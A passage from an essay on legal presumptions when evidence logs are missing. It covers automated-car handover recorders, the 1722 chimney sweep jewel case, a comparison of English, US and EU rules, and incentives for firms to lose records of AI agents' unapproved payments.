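| 17:42:17 | Collision |

The system kept driving for six seconds after its request at 17:42:10, because it has to keep control while it waits for the driver. If he had not responded, it could have begun slowing to a stop no earlier than 17:42:20, ten seconds after the request. If the collision had happened at 17:42:13, the recorder's data would have disproved a claim that he was already steering.

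The log can't show whether one second was long enough for him to understand the situation, or whether the car should have alerted him earlier. He may also have turned the wheel by accident and believed that the car was still driving. The log would correctly show that the system was off, but it wouldn't show that he had decided to take control. National law determines who pays, and it may hold the maker responsible for a collision just after a bad handover.

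The recorder works well because it only has to distinguish two possible controllers, and the driver's act of switching the system on is easy to detect. One weakness is that the carmaker, a possible defendant, designs the recorder, but approval authorities check the design before the car goes on sale.

### When the record is missing

In 1722 a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, who kept the stones. The goldsmith did not produce them at trial, so the judge told the jury to presume they were of the finest quality that would fit the setting. The principle that a court may assume the worst against someone who withholds evidence is still important, but modern rules apply it very unevenly.

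| Rule | What happens if the record is missing or defective |
|---|---|
| Section 69, until 2000 | The prosecution cannot use a record unless it shows that the computer worked |
| English presumption, since 2000 | The court accepts the record until someone raises evidence of a fault |
| US federal civil procedure | The court may presume that lost data were unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of them |
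| EU AI Act | Regulators may fine a firm that failed to keep required logs |
| EU product liability directive of 2024 | The court presumes that a product is defective if the maker withholds evidence it must disclose, and the maker can rebut this |
| UN Regulation 157 | The automated system cannot switch on unless the recorder is working |

The American rule protects parties who lose data by accident. A careless party may still have to repair the harm to its opponent's case, but courts can impose the most severe measures only if intent is proven. Intent is hard to prove when logs disappear, because deliberate deletion can look just like a storage failure.

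The EU directive is tougher. It applies to products, including software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Its preamble says that a product without legally required logging equipment should also be presumed defective, so a maker can't avoid a claim by leaving the equipment out. However, only individuals can claim under the directive, for harm such as injury or damaged property. A firm that lost money to an unapproved payment would need another legal route.

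A fine for losing a log may be too small to make a firm keep it. Suppose a log would prove that an agent made a payment nobody approved, making the firm liable for €1 million. Without the log, the injured party has a 30% chance of winning, so the firm's expected cost falls to €300,000. Even after a €100,000 fine, the firm would be €600,000 better off without the log.

The remedy is to treat the action as unapproved unless the firm can prove otherwise with evidence it did not control, such as the grant log of an outside authorization server. The firm would then owe €1 million with or without its own log. An honest firm could protect itself cheaply by depositing encrypted copies of its log elsewhere.

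Even this leaves an incentive when the log contains something worse than the lack of an approval. The log might show that the manager refused the payment and a director ordered the agent to make it anyway, which could cost the firm €3 million. The court should therefore presume the worst that the missing log could plausibly have shown, as the judge did with the jewel.

That presumption should apply only to the party responsible for keeping the record. If a firm loses its logs and then accuses a manager of approving a fraudulent payment, the gap should count against the firm, not the manager. Criminal courts must also presume innocence, so a missing log should not be enough to convict an individual, even one who was responsible for keeping it. Regulators can be stricter with organizations, for example by suspending their permission to use the system. In disputes between states, a treaty would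 have to state the presumption in advance, because there may be no court with the power to order disclosure.

The automated car avoids much of this trouble because its system cannot start if the recorder has failed. A bank could similarly refuse any payment from an agent until an outside server confirmed that it had stored the approval. A failure of that server could then stop all the firm's payments. The bank could let a person make urgent payments by telephone during an outage, but it would have to count those payments, because a firm could otherwise cause outages deliberately to avoid keeping records.
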